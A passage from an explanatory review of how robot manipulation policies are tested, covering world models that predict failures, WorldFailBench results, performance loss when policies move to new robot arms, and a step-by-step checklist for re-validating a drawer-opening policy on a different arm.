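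Choromanski and colleagues then edited the starting images to add new objects or change the background, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Veo's videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

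The same method can explore situations that would be dangerous to set up. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot did both again when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. This is good evidence that a world model can find real hazards, but the published examples don't show how many predicted hazards were false or how many real ones it missed. Veo also had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes made new objects appear.

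*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match. Its world model's estimated success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates, over 90 sessions per policy. However, the model received the action sequences the policies had produced, so the test left out the errors that build up when a policy reacts to generated images.

### Do world models fail the way robots do?

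Predicting how often a policy fails is easier than predicting how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, not including Veo, on both. The main results cover five policies and 20 two-armed tasks, with 50 attempts for each combination. These results compare the learned world models with RoboTwin, a hand-written physics simulator, and not with real robots.

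They sorted failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage at which each attempt went wrong. They also found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points, and checked whether the world models predicted the difference.

The baseline is a second run of the physics simulator. The table shows the best result among the seven world models on each measure.

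| Measure | Best world model | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Average error in the rates of planning and execution failures | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Correct direction of change when an object moves | 68.5% | 100% |
| Correct direction of change when an object turns | 59.0% | 95% |
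| Correct direction of change when an object's size changes | 75.8% | 100% |

In a task of ordering blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. A world model called DreamDojo estimated these rates at 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have tried to fix placing when grasping was the larger problem.

The world models also made policies look too robust. In 95.2% of comparisons, they underestimated how much the success rate changed between the two scenes in a pair. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

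The low success correlations don't contradict the results for Veo. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task, which is a harder test than ranking policies by their average over many tasks. Veo had also been fine-tuned on a large dataset from the robot it was simulating.

The confusion between types of failure matters most for specification gaming. A robot that skilfully opens the wrong drawer has a different problem from one that fumbles the right drawer, and the first section's table depends on telling such cases apart. A world model that misjudges the rates of these failures by 16 points or more can help researchers choose what to test on the robot, but it can't establish which problem the robot has.

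### How much a new arm can change the result

*PointPilot* (2026) reports results for a vision-language-action model called X-VLA with different robot arms in the same simulator. With ALOHA arms, which it had trained on, X-VLA grabbed a roller in all 100 trials. By the formula above, its failure rate was probably below 3%, but that bound applies only to the ALOHA arms. With two kinds of arm that it had not trained on, X-VLA succeeded in 79 trials (ARX) and 21 trials (Piper).

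The loss depends on the policy's design as well as on the arm. The PointPilot policy predicts how the object should move and leaves a separate program to work out the arm's movements. It succeeded in 98, 85 and 79 trials. *Cloak* (2026) hides the gripper from the policy's camera images, and the policy's average progress score fell only slightly, from 88.0 on the original gripper to between 81.8 and 86.3 on three new bodies.

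Simple descriptions of a robot, such as its number of joints, don't predict well how much performance a policy will lose on it. *SkelWAM* (2026) tested one policy on ten new robots, and among those with seven joints, success rates ranged from 19% to 62%. Changing even one dimension of a robot can matter. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a network learned to predict which parts of an object a gripper could wrap around. When trained with one gripper and tested with another that opened wider, its predictions overlapped the correct regions by 27%, compared with 63% for a network trained with the wider gripper. The two set-ups were otherwise identical.

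Published transfer scores also answer different questions, depending on how the researchers ran the test:

- *RoboMorpher* (2026) counts only scenes that a planning program could solve with the new body. If the planner rejects 40% of scenes and the policy succeeds in 80% of the rest, the score is 80% but the owner sees at most 48% over all scenes, assuming the rejected ones really are impossible.
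- *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) roughly doubles the usual time limits so that slow arms don't fail for speed alone. An owner with a moving conveyor belt would need the original limits.
- *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) continues training with 50 demonstrations from the new robot, so its results are not zero-shot.
- *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) tests tasks that are new for a particular arm, but the policy had already used that arm for other tasks.

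Ai and colleagues ask researchers to report details such as how the policy controls the robot and what information it receives about the new body. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the difference between a score of 80% in one study and 60% in another could be due to the tests rather than the policies.

### Which evidence to renew

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews safety research on robot arms and separates claims by how much they depend on the robot's body. Knowledge about meaning, such as that glass is fragile or that robots should avoid people, may transfer fairly well. Claims about space need checking against the new robot's shape, reach, load and camera calibration. Claims about contact depend even more on the particular gripper, touch sensors and motors. These distinctions are a reasoned judgement, not an experimental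 result. Kim and colleagues also recommend stating which tests to repeat after a change to the sensors or the policy.

An error in one category can cause a failure in another. *LAP* (2026) describes a policy on an unfamiliar arm that was supposed to pick up a tissue but often overshot and grasped the tissue box. The policy may have interpreted the instruction correctly, but its poor aim made it grasp the wrong object. Earlier evidence that a policy chooses the right object is therefore a reason to expect the same on a new arm, but this still needs to be checked on that arm.

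*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) makes a similar point about robots directed by a general-purpose AI model. The strategy of looking in a drawer before a cabinet could work on many bodies, but only if the new robot can reach and see into both. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a robot's operating rules also remain valid when its body or workplace changes.

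### Moving a drawer-opening policy to another arm

Suppose a frozen policy opens whichever kitchen drawer its owner names. It has passed 120 hardware trials on a seven-joint arm whose gripper opens to 140 mm. The owner wants to run it on a six-joint arm with an 85 mm gripper and a camera in a different place. The checks below start with those that take the least effort.

1. List every difference, including joint limits, top speed, motor delays and the meaning of each command. Check that the software has the right robot selected. The two arms in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* produce inputs of the same size, so a wrong setting might not cause an error message.
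2. Calculate whether the new arm can reach each handle and pull each drawer fully open without hitting anything. Report the drawers it can't open as a limit of the robot, instead of quietly leaving them out of the tests.
3. Fit the simulator to the new arm and run the policy there. The old paired trials corrected the simulator for the old arm, so a method like SureSim needs new pairs.
4. Search for failures again. Start with the situations that were hardest for the old arm, then add handles close to 85 mm across, which the old gripper could hold easily.
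5. On the real arm, ask for each drawer in turn at low speed, with someone ready to stop the robot. Record which drawer it reaches for separately from whether the drawer opens. If it chooses correctly in 30 out of 30 varied trials, the rate of wrong choices is probably below 9.5%.
6. Measure the grip and pulling forces from scratch. The old figures don't apply to a different gripper, even if every drawer opens.
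7. Recalibrate any failure detector on successful attempts by the new arm. If the policy will continue to learn, check the reward model on videos of the new arm too, including some in which it opens the wrong drawer.
8. Start the count of hardware trials again at zero. Choose the drawer, its contents and the lighting at random for each trial, in proportions that match the owner's kitchen. Sixty clean trials give a bound of 4.9%, and getting back to 2.5% takes 120.

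If the two arms are similar, a statistician could count the old trials as partial evidence instead of starting from zero, but would need to know how closely success on one arm predicts success on the other. X-VLA's results on ARX and Piper show how much that can vary between two new arms. Kim and colleagues describe reducing the burden of repeated testing as an open research problem.

A second arm of the same model still needs some checks, though fewer. Ai and colleagues point out that robots of the same design differ in manufacturing, calibration, load and controller settings. For the drawer policy, the reach calculations would normally still hold, but the force measurements and a short set of hardware trials would be worth repeating.
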